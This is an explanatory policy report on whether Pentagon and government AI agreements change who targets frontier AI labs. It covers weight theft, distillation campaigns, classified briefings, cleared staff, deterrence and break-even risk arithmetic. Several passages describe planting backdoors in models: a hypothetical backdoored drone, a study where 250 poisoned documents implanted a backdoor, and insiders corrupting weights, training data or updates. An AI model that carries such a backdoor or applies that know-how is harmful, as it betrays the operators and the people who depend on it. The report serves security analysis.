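# How defense contracts and government partnerships change who targets an AI developer

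## What a target profile is and how a contract could change it

From late 2024, the American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) began to sell it to the armed forces. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had become known for their civilian products. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense had agreements with eight technology firms, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on its classified networks. The department, or Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

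Foreign intelligence services are interested in companies that supply an army and in companies that own valuable technology. The AI developers owned valuable technology before they signed agreements with governments, so it is not obvious what those agreements changed. The agreements may have attracted new attackers or given existing ones new reasons to attack. They may also have brought government protection that offsets the added risk.

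### Models, weights and secrets

Training a large AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Under the definition RAND (2024) uses, a frontier model matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains such models.

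Weights attract thieves because they hold the results of expensive training in one set of files. RAND, a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two early frontier models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which may be possible to work out from the weights. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict what the stolen copy does. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture.

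States spy on companies for two broad reasons: to get something they want and cannot quickly make themselves, or to learn about another country's forces. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes what a leading state's best cyber unit would want from a large weapons maker: design files, source code and project timelines for missiles and aircraft. A state needs a factory to use a stolen missile design but only a data center to use stolen model weights, so an AI developer is worth stealing from even if it knows nothing about any country's forces. American intelligence chiefs treat AI as strategic. Their 2026 threat assessment called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and noted its use in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

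Defense work adds a second kind of secret, classified information. The US government classifies information whose disclosure would harm national security, at three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for companies that handle it, reserves "secret" for material whose disclosure could reasonably cause "serious damage". A classified network is a government network, separated from the internet, that carries this material.

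A company that needs access to classified information must first become a cleared contractor by obtaining a facility clearance, an official finding that it is eligible to see such information up to a given level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, officials must first find that access meets a legitimate government need. A foreign intelligence service that learns of a clearance therefore knows that classified work exists or is coming. It still doesn't know where the classified material is, because a clearance alone doesn't authorize a company to store it, and some contractors see it only on government premises.

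### Four questions about an attacker

A target profile describes who wants to attack an organization, what they want, how hard they will try, and which route they will take. A defense agreement could change any of these, and not necessarily all in the same direction.

RAND sorts attack operations into five categories by capacity. The middle category includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The top category covers highly resourced state operations, which even the most advanced states mount infrequently. Most discussion of AI theft concerns China, though War on the Rocks (2025) also pointed to Russia's capable intelligence services. A state without the data centers to run a stolen frontier model has little use for the weights, but it may care a great deal about what American forces do with the model. A defense agreement could therefore give such a state a reason to target the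 developer.

The clearest change may be in what attackers want. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI systems, suggests that states may be especially interested in tampering with military ones. Its hypothetical example is a drone with a backdoor, a concealed behavior that a particular signal triggers. The drone passes every test but fails to engage when it recognizes the enemy's markers in battle. A rival that wants American drones to fail this way needs access to the original model. Military use creates this motive for sabotage almost by itself, whereas a rival that only wants a good model can use a copy and has no reason to damage the original.

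How hard an attacker tries depends on what it could gain and what would happen if it were caught. RAND's top category of attackers can assign a dedicated team to study one organization and build tools to attack it. But *AI Integrity* points out that attackers who are exposed face diplomatic consequences and a risk of retaliation. A Pentagon agreement might make a developer a more valuable target, but it might also make a state more hesitant to steal from it. Nobody knows how strong that deterrent would be. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems or to punish attacks on them.

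RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that run from unpatched software to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. In one of them, distillation, the attacker puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's abilities without a break-in or the weights themselves. The attack surface is the sum of the systems, people and suppliers through which an attacker could get in. An agreement could enlarge it by adding a second copy of the model at a government site, an outside firm that installs the copy, or a group of cleared employees whom a foreign service would like to recruit. Extra copies of sensitive data and vendors with access both appear on RAND's list. A copy on an isolated network is harder to reach from outside, but RAND's list also includes ways into isolated networks.

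### Three meanings of "target"

People who say that a defense contract "makes a company a target" can mean quite different things.

An intelligence target is an organization that a foreign state spies on. A state can do this without a declared conflict or a legal basis under the victim's law.

A military objective is an object that the law of war allows a party to a conflict to attack. The legal test applies to a particular building or machine and what it does, so one of a company's data centers could qualify while its headquarters did not. A data center that serves both soldiers and civilians, called a dual-use object, is harder to classify.

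A sanctions target is a company that a government has listed in order to cut off or restrict dealings with it. The government only has to sign and publicize the listing, which requires no hacking or war. It may do this out of anger over an arms sale.

These kinds of targeting can occur separately. Gekker and colleagues recount that US prosecutors won the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs, for China's benefit. The theft did not make Google's offices lawful to bomb, and it did not require any government to put Google on a sanctions list. Evidence that a lab is an intelligence target therefore doesn't show that its buildings are in danger, and a lab's presence on a foreign blacklist doesn't prove that spies have targeted it.

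### The claims under test

The exposure claim is that a defense agreement adds attackers, motives or routes of attack beyond those a developer would face anyway. The comparison is between a lab that signed an agreement and the same lab, with the same models, had it declined. Everyone agrees that frontier labs with Pentagon contracts face serious spies, but that doesn't show that the contracts added to the threat.

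Gekker and colleagues come close to claiming that classified work attracts more attackers to an AI lab. They write that labs increasingly face threats like those of defense contractors, and that the need to protect sensitive assets grows as labs handle classified information for government projects. But they are arguing for better vetting of staff, and they do not measure whether more attackers targeted a lab after it took on classified work. Their two leading examples, the Google theft and North Korean operatives who took American technology jobs under stolen identities, can be explained without a defense contract.

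There is a decent argument for the offset claim, which holds that government backing adds enough protection to compensate. RAND grades defenses on five security levels. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs using private money could reach the third level in about a year and the fourth in two to three years. The fifth, which is meant to withstand states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. Those agencies can offer classified warnings, counterintelligence help (finding and stopping foreign spies), secure sites and test attacks that resemble a foreign state's. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. Still, a private company probably could not get classified warnings from anyone else.

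A lab may not receive the help that is available to it. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told a congressional committee in July 2026 that the intelligence agencies needed to devote more resources to protecting American AI companies. This was more than two months after the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements. The rules for cleared contractors also protect classified information, which does not include weights a company trained for its ordinary customers unless an official classifies them. A lab could therefore protect its government work well and still have its main model stolen through its commercial operations.

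"Enough to compensate" is a demanding standard. Suppose, for illustration, that ten serious operations a year target a lab and each independently has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent. If an agreement doubles the attempts to twenty, protection must cut each attempt's chance to about 2.5 percent to keep the lab's overall risk the same. If the agreement also puts something more damaging within the attackers' reach, protection must cut that chance further. If the agreement adds only one or two attempts, fairly modest help is enough. Judging the offset claim therefore requires some idea of how much exposure the agreement adds.

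The main rival to the exposure claim is the capability explanation, that attackers come because the models are good and would come with or without a contract. Strong evidence for it came on 8 September 2026, when three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that six Chinese companies had run distillation campaigns against American models since at least late 2024. The title of their advisory calls the campaigns "industrial-scale" (NSA, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Claude was among them even though Anthropic had no part in the May agreements. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) explains that the Pentagon had barred the company as a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that the government considers a possible security threat,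 after a dispute over limits on military use.

The example has limits. Claude had been running on the Pentagon's classified networks before the dispute, so Anthropic was a former military supplier rather than a company that had never supplied the military. The agencies accused companies of the distillation, "likely with Chinese government aware[ness]" in the words of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), which is a lesser accusation than an operation by a state's own spies. And because distillation copies a model's abilities, the example shows what people who want a cheaper good model will do, but almost nothing about people who want to know how American forces use one.

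A lab's capability could set the basic level of danger, and a contract could add to it. How much the contract adds matters in practice because, if the amount is close to zero, a lab that turns down military work gains no safety and may give up useful protection.

### What the evidence can settle

Contract documents can help test the exposure claim because they show what an agreement places inside a company and who gains access to it. They can establish that a new route for attack exists, but not that anyone has used it. Even this is difficult for the AI agreements. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that little detail about them is public. Adversaries' statements and strikes are better evidence of who might target a company and why, though the statements may be exaggerated. The history of older military suppliers covers a much longer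 period, but those companies mostly made things that a thief could not immediately use.

Incident records are the closest thing to direct evidence, but they are badly incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A year without reported attacks after a lab signs with the Pentagon is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. The offset claim depends on the records of protective programs, including what agencies do under NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in the national security agencies. These records can list the help a company received, but they rarely show which attacks that help stopped. And if the government would protect every frontier lab because of its models, the protection can't be credited to the contract.

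A proper test of whether defense agreements attract attacks would assign them at random to equally capable labs and count the attacks on each, which no government will do. The Pentagon wants the best models, so it signs with the companies that would draw the most spies anyway. The models also improved rapidly while the agreements multiplied, so either could explain a rise in attacks after 2024. The counts would be unreliable too, because a lab with government help is likely to notice more intrusions, and its recorded attacks could double after it signs even if the true number stayed the same.

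## What the agreements put inside the companies

Companies and agencies announced most of the agreements, and a lawsuit later made public more than 400 pages of contract papers. These records help show whether a lab gained information, people or extra copies of a model that a foreign intelligence service would want, and that the lab wouldn't have had without the government as a customer.

### The agreements, company by company

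Meta took the smallest risk with its models because anyone could already download them. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that Meta was making Llama, its family of AI models, available to American defense agencies and their contractors. The partners included the arms maker Lockheed Martin and Scale AI, which prepares data and tunes models. The announcement gave military users Meta's support but didn't change who could get the weights.

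Meta then took on more ordinary defense work, agreeing in May 2025 to build headsets with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. The headsets are meant to help soldiers see more of a battlefield and control autonomous machines on it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025). Anduril (2025) reported that the two companies had already submitted a joint paper for an Army headset program.

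Anthropic went into classified work early. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described a deal to offer Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, on a system running on Amazon's cloud. The system was rated Impact Level 6. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that this Pentagon rating covers computer systems holding information classified up to secret. By June 2025 Anthropic had also built Claude Gov, a set of custom models for national security agencies.

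OpenAI partnered with Anduril in December 2024 to work on defenses against drones. The next month it signed an agreement with the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract to build prototypes. OpenAI (2025) gave health care for service members, analysis of purchasing data and cyber defense as examples of work under that contract. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the contract also covered frontline warfighting. A foreign intelligence service would care about that difference, which someone who read only the company's announcement would have missed.

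Earlier in 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to let its AI be used for surveillance or for technologies mainly intended to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. This removed an obstacle to agreements that could give Google access to secrets. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

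| Company | Date | Agreement or change | Where the model or product goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2024 | Llama opened to defense users | Partners' clouds and agencies' own data centers |
| Meta | May 2025 | Headsets with Anduril | Equipment for soldiers |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | Claude offered through Palantir and Amazon | Palantir's system for information up to secret |
| Anthropic | By June 2025 | Claude Gov | Classified environments |
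| Anthropic | July 2025 | Pentagon prototypes, up to $200 million | Various Pentagon organizations |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | Partnership with Anduril | Defenses against drones |
| OpenAI | January 2025 | Agreement with the national laboratories | Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Pentagon prototypes, up to $200 million | Administrative and warfighting uses |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | Classified agreement | Cloud on the Pentagon's classified network |
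| Google | 2025 | Weapons and surveillance pledge dropped | None |
| Google | July 2025 | Pentagon prototypes, up to $200 million | Various Pentagon organizations |
| xAI | July 2025 | Pentagon prototypes, up to $200 million | Various Pentagon organizations |
| Eight companies, including OpenAI and Google | 1 May 2026 | Classified-network agreements | Networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 |

Some of these agreements are easy to count twice. CDAO's July 2025 announcement includes OpenAI at the same ceiling as its June contract and does not make clear whether this was a new award. In May 2026 OpenAI said that its place on the Pentagon's list reflected the classified agreement it had already announced, according to SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI*. Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified environments for years, so the May agreements may have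 changed little for them.

The contract ceilings can also mislead. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported that the Pentagon committed $1.9 million when OpenAI's contract began, less than 1 percent of the maximum. The dollar figures are a poor guide to how much sensitive material was shared.

### The contract papers

The contract documents are better evidence of what each side agreed to do than the announcements, which are partly advertising. The documents are public because The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. The Intercept published its account in September 2026. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to rely more on the contract language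 it quotes than on its commentary.

All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on "DoD operational missions and threats". The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The Intercept reports that briefings would take place in classified and unclassified settings, and that engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises.

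The mission briefings would probably interest a foreign intelligence service most. Through them, somebody at the lab may now know what a military command is worried about and which problems it wants a model to solve, which a lab that sold only to businesses would have no reason to hear. But the provision describes only what the companies could receive. A company may have attended many briefings or none, and a briefing in a government building may leave nothing on the company's computers.

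The agreements also call for the labs to give the Pentagon forecasts of their own future models, which are among their more valuable secrets. A spy who wanted to know what OpenAI or Google expected of its models in a year could try a government office as well as the company. This is an inference from the contract language, since no public document shows how detailed the forecasts were or where officials stored them.

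Under its amendment of 27 February 2026, OpenAI places engineers within the military to help government employees install and use the system. They may work in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". A combatant command is a headquarters that directs American forces in a region or for a specific function, so some OpenAI engineers could work close to the people who plan operations.

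The government heavily redacted many of the documents. It blacked out descriptions of products added in later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified deployments when it published its account. The missing parts presumably include the most sensitive work, so a list of new assets based on these documents is likely to be incomplete.

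There is also some doubt about which version of the contract was final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version labeled P00003, in which the Pentagon asked for a special model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. OpenAI replied that the refusal clause came from an earlier draft and that the company had rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours.

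OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. If the government's lawyer could not tell which version was in force, outsiders should be careful about treating any single clause as settled. The evidence for the information-sharing provision is stronger because it appears in all four companies' agreements.

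### Who holds the weights

Government customers run models in several ways, and each way puts a copy of the weights in different hands.

The clearest case is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. Under the January 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with two other nuclear laboratories. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network. Planned uses include research on how plutonium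 ages.

At Los Alamos, the government holds a copy of the weights on its own machine. The Department of Energy oversees the lab, so this copy is separate from the Pentagon contracts, and someone who studied only those contracts would miss it.

The arrangement for Claude is less clear. Palantir provided the system that military users saw, Amazon provided the computers, and Anthropic made the model. Anthropic confirmed in July 2025 that Claude was part of Palantir's work on classified networks and that Claude Gov ran on Amazon's infrastructure. A government cloud region is a set of a cloud company's machines reserved for official users, so the weights of a model running there must be on that company's hardware. The public record does not show whether Amazon's or Palantir's employees could copy the weights, or whether Anthropic encrypted them to prevent this. At a minimum, the security of that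 copy depended on companies other than Anthropic.

OpenAI says it keeps more control under its February 2026 agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates. The agreement excludes "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI presents this exclusion as a barrier to autonomous weapons, but it also helps protect the weights, because an enemy who captures a drone can't extract the model from it.

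OpenAI's account doesn't say who owns the machines. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reproduces a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the models would go into the Pentagon's classified network. A network cut off from the internet can't send questions to OpenAI's ordinary servers, so a copy of the weights is almost certainly inside it. The copy at Los Alamos, by contrast, is a reported fact. "Company-run" here means that OpenAI controls the software, though it may not possess the disks.

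Llama is different because its weights are public. Clegg said IBM was bringing Llama to national security agencies in data centers the agencies manage, and that Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds. A thief who stole the original model from any of these systems would get nothing that isn't already free to download.

A well-guarded extra copy of a model's weights adds little to the risk of theft when the company's own copy is easier to reach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers have a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from the company's systems in a given year and an independent 0.5 percent chance of stealing them from an isolated government computer. The chance of theft by at least one route is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.995), or about 5.5 percent. The extra copy adds much more risk if a contractor handling it is careless.

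The copy of o3's weights at Los Alamos has also lost value because newer models have overtaken o3, and a state that stole it today would gain little. But Vox reported that the laboratory planned to open two more supercomputers for AI work in the summer of 2026, so it may receive newer weights too.

### What else a spy could look for

Military-tuned models are the best documented of the new assets. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models that understand intelligence and defense documents better and refuse less often when handling classified material. Scale AI tuned Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which can help plan operations and analyze an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. OpenAI offers custom national security models on a limited basis.

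A rival with a good model of its own might still want one of these military versions, because it could use a stolen copy to test which false reports fool the model. Models can also memorize parts of their training data, so a version trained on military files might leak some of them. That second risk is an inference, and it depends on what the Pentagon supplied. For Defense Llama, the obvious target is Scale AI, so Meta's partnership may have exposed Scale AI more than Meta.

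The evidence that companies hold government information is weaker. The contracts permit the Pentagon to share it, and Anthropic described plans to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" and to exchange operational feedback. But no public document lists which government files, if any, are on a company's computers. Anthropic could have done all of the tuning inside a government system without keeping any of the data.

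Records of military use exist. The War Department reported that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, its AI platform, in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Breaking Defense noted that the platform is unclassified. A spy would learn nothing useful from a single question about a helicopter part, but thousands of such questions from one base might show which aircraft can't fly. Whether the developers keep any of these records is unknown.

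One exchange suggests that Anthropic knew little about how the military used its tools. Bloomberg asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept reports that Amodei did not know. The company may have had no detailed records, or he may not have had access to them.

OpenAI may see more. It says it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's limits by running classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. To do this, the classifiers must read the military's prompts. If they stay inside the classified network and report nothing outside it, OpenAI's offices gain no new secrets. But if OpenAI's cleared employees review the flagged cases, they learn what the military has been asking. A lab that insists on checking how soldiers use its model may therefore gain knowledge that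 a foreign service wants.

Those cleared employees are also a documented asset. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions researchers with security clearances who would advise on nuclear security work, and the February 2026 agreement adds cleared engineers and safety researchers. The companies have not published how many cleared employees they have. An engineer who knows both how a model works and how a military command uses it would be a better recruit for a foreign intelligence service than someone who knows only one. The claim that foreign services have noticed this is an inference.

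The last asset is a way into the military's own systems. According to OpenAI's account, the company updates the classifiers in its classified deployment, so software has an approved route from the company to the network. An attacker who corrupted an update inside OpenAI might get the company to deliver it. If a saboteur had altered the o3 weights before they went into the briefcases, armed guards would have escorted the altered weights into a nuclear weapons laboratory. The danger is inferred from these documented deliveries, and it depends on how well the government inspects what arrives, which nobody has made public.

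Faster software updates get repairs to soldiers sooner but leave inspectors less time to catch a tampered update. Anduril says updates for its Army headset system, which once took 180 days, now reach the field in under 18 hours. That figure is for Anduril's system and doesn't show how often a lab updates a model on a classified network.

### Where the paper trail stops

Some of these assets might have existed without any defense work. OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos to assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a lab could want employees with security clearances just so they can receive warnings about spies. The contracts don't show what a lab would have done without them. The mission briefings and the engineers in military commands are the hardest to explain without defense work.

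The contracts also don't show how foreign intelligence services responded. A service already trying to steal model weights may have added people to target the military work, reassigned the people it had, or carried on as before.

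## What reasoning about incentives predicts

A foreign intelligence service has limited money and staff, so it must choose which operations to run. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, against targets of every kind. The figure is old, but it suggests that even a rich country carries out only hundreds of serious operations a year. States also have few zero-days, which are software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. *AI Integrity* notes that a state may be unwilling to "waste" one on a lower-priority target.

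An operation makes sense for a state if the likely gain outweighs the resources required plus the expected damage from getting caught, and a defense agreement could change all three.

### Reasons to attack more

A defense agreement can give an AI lab more secrets worth stealing, but it may not lead to more attempts to steal them. Suppose a state already has a team trying to steal a lab's model weights, and the lab then starts to receive military briefings. Once inside, the same team can also look for notes from the briefings, so the agreement makes the break-in more valuable without adding an attempt. An agreement adds attempts when the new secrets are somewhere else, such as in the memory of an engineer who works at a military command, because the state needs a separate operation to reach that engineer.

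Some of the new secrets may be easier to steal than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. What an engineer hears in a briefing can presumably leak the same way.

An AI developer's most valuable secrets probably have nothing to do with its defense agreements. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the greatest danger is the theft of models that labs have built but not released. China could use them to speed up its own AI research and strengthen its military. A lab has such models whether or not it works for the Pentagon, so also holding military briefings may make it only a slightly more valuable target.

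The better argument for expecting more attempts is that military customers attract intelligence agencies with no commercial interest in AI. An agency that collects information on American forces has its own budget, and it could learn little of what it wants from a lab with only business customers. California Insider's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* quotes Google's finding that hackers linked to Russia, along with politically motivated "hacktivists", were trying to break into defense contractors, particularly those that work on drones. OpenAI does related work through its partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones. Google was describing defense companies in general, so it is a guess that the same hackers would target a lab.

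A rival could also read a large defense agreement as a sign that Washington considers AI decisive, and spend more on stealing the technology. This effect is probably small, because American intelligence chiefs already say in public that AI is strategically important.

### When sabotage pays

A saboteur gains only if the damage hurts an opponent, and there are two quite different ways that could happen.

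*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a state could slow down a rival's AI program. Spies would first learn the details of a project. Insiders, perhaps under threat, would then tamper with the weights or the training data, while hackers quietly degraded the training so that the finished model performed poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states could do this because they fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage, or that it will build an AI system with dangerous goals of its own. A state with either fear would target the most advanced lab, even if that lab refused all military work.

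A state might instead want a particular military or government tool to fail, as with the backdoored drone. The tool could also be something other than a weapon. In an example from *AI Integrity*, North Korea learns that the US government uses AI agents to speed up its paperwork, which would give it a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in them. The Cipher Brief also predicts that the risk of sabotage will grow as Anthropic and OpenAI work with defense contractors.

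*AI Integrity* concedes that states are unlikely to invest much in sabotaging AI at its current level, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. States have mostly reserved sabotage for military programs and critical infrastructure. But the Pentagon is putting frontier models on classified networks, which makes the models more like those targets, so sabotage may become more likely.

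If a lab builds its military model on the same base as its commercial ones, a saboteur could corrupt that base without entering a classified network. *AI Integrity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider could post such documents online and hope that a lab collects them for training, but can't control whether they get past the lab's filters. The data labs use in later stages of training is mostly private, so an attacker who wanted to corrupt it would usually need someone inside the company.

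An attacker drawn by a lab's military customer could get in through the lab's ordinary operations. Guards and isolated networks around the classified copy of the model would not stop this kind of attack.

### Whether a top target can rise further

The main theoretical argument against the exposure claim is that a company that is already a top target for every spy can't become a higher priority. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) called American AI companies likely "prime targets" for foreign states in March 2024, before the defense agreements. More recent statements also point to what the companies have built. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), the head of China's Ministry of State Security names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber because of their hacking abilities. The chief executive of Strider,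 which tracks state espionage, says spies target the largest technology companies "in the same way" as countries, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

Saturation is most plausible for China and for the theft of weights. If Beijing has already assigned its best team to OpenAI, a Pentagon contract can't make it assign a better one. The argument is weaker for other attackers, because a lab can be the top target of a service that steals technology and of no interest to one that studies troop movements. Axios also reported that experts expected AI developers to become bigger targets than chipmakers and biotechnology companies, so in 2024 they still saw room for the threat to grow.

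The purpose of attacks could also change while their number stays the same, so counting them would not reveal the change. Suppose a lab faces ten serious attempts a year both before and after it signs a defense contract, but three of the attackers switch from trying to steal weights to trying to find out what a military command asks the model.

AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes an AI tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets hackers pursue several organizations at once. If such tools make attacks easy enough, a state no longer has to choose among valuable targets and can attack them all, whether or not they have defense contracts. But it still has to choose where to spend a year recruiting an engineer. A defense agreement should therefore mainly affect which developers a state targets with operations that take a lot of resources,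 which are also the operations outsiders are least likely to hear about.

### Whether the government connection scares attackers off

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that government work could deter attacks. It examines partnerships between AI developers and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, three of which work on nuclear weapons.

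Classified nuclear weapons systems run on isolated networks, but AI training, data preparation and shared cloud tools often run on less restricted systems nearby. A hacker who broke into one of these less restricted systems to steal a commercial model might also come across information related to nuclear work. American officials could mistake the theft for an attempt to scout nuclear systems, and they might retaliate harshly where they would otherwise have done little or nothing. CSIS argues that an adversary has to take this risk into account.

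The threat works only if attackers realize they are near something nuclear and expect the United States to identify them. CSIS acknowledges that identifying attackers is difficult. The threat is also much more believable at Los Alamos than at a Pentagon office that uses a model to analyze purchasing data, so most of the AI labs' defense work is probably less protected.

AsiaOne, relaying The New York Times, reports that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex in recent breaches of several American agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. If the officials are right, some attackers accept the risk of angering two of the country's most powerful security agencies.

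The risk that an intrusion will be misunderstood discourages careful spies, but it also makes careless ones more dangerous. CSIS warns that an intrusion could escalate. Even if deterrence reduces the number of break-ins, each one could be more likely to cause a crisis.

CSIS also expects that as the laboratories strengthen their defenses, attackers will turn to "softer links in the chain". The Trump administration plans an American Science Cloud that would share laboratory data with companies and universities, and every new partner or cloud connection would give attackers another way in. CSIS points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. In an earlier case, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on AI security, China obtained many of the plans for the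 F-35 fighter partly by going after less secure companies in the project.

An AI developer may be easier to attack than the government partner it works with. A spy who wants to know about Los Alamos's research but finds the laboratory too well defended or too risky to target could try OpenAI's staff instead. Deterrence would then protect the laboratory but divert some of its attackers to the company. If the company is well defended too, they might move on to a cloud provider or a small contractor.

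### A break-even calculation

So an agreement could bring more attempts while government help makes each one less likely to succeed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a larger version of this trade-off, in which Western companies merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) into one project close to the US government. Forethought expects the weights would be harder to steal but rivals would want them more, and it doesn't know which effect would be larger. It thinks the merger would be better at keeping out weaker thieves than at stopping China, which would have the skill and a stronger reason to try.

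For a defense agreement, the earlier arithmetic about ten and twenty operations a year follows a general formula. If a lab faces *n* independent serious attempts in a year, and each has a chance *s* of success, then:

chance of at least one successful theft in a year = 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The numbers below are illustrative. A lab faces ten attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and an agreement raises the number of attempts to fifteen. In the case where protection covers only the classified deployment, 30 percent of attempts are assumed to target it.

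| Illustrative case | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Agreement, no extra protection | 15 | 1% | 14.0% |
| Agreement, protection that breaks even | 15 | 0.67% | 9.6% |
| Agreement, success rate halved for the classified deployment only | 15 | 0.5% for 30% of attempts, 1% for the rest | 12.0% |
| Agreement, classified deployment impossible to rob | 15 | 0% for 30% of attempts, 1% for the rest | 10.0% |
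| Saturation, success rate halved for the classified deployment only | 10 | 0.5% for 30% of attempts, 1% for the rest | 8.2% |

When *s* is small, the yearly chance is close to *n* multiplied by *s*. If the number of attempts rises by half, the success rate must fall by about a third to keep that chance the same. That is a fairly modest improvement if it applies to the whole company.

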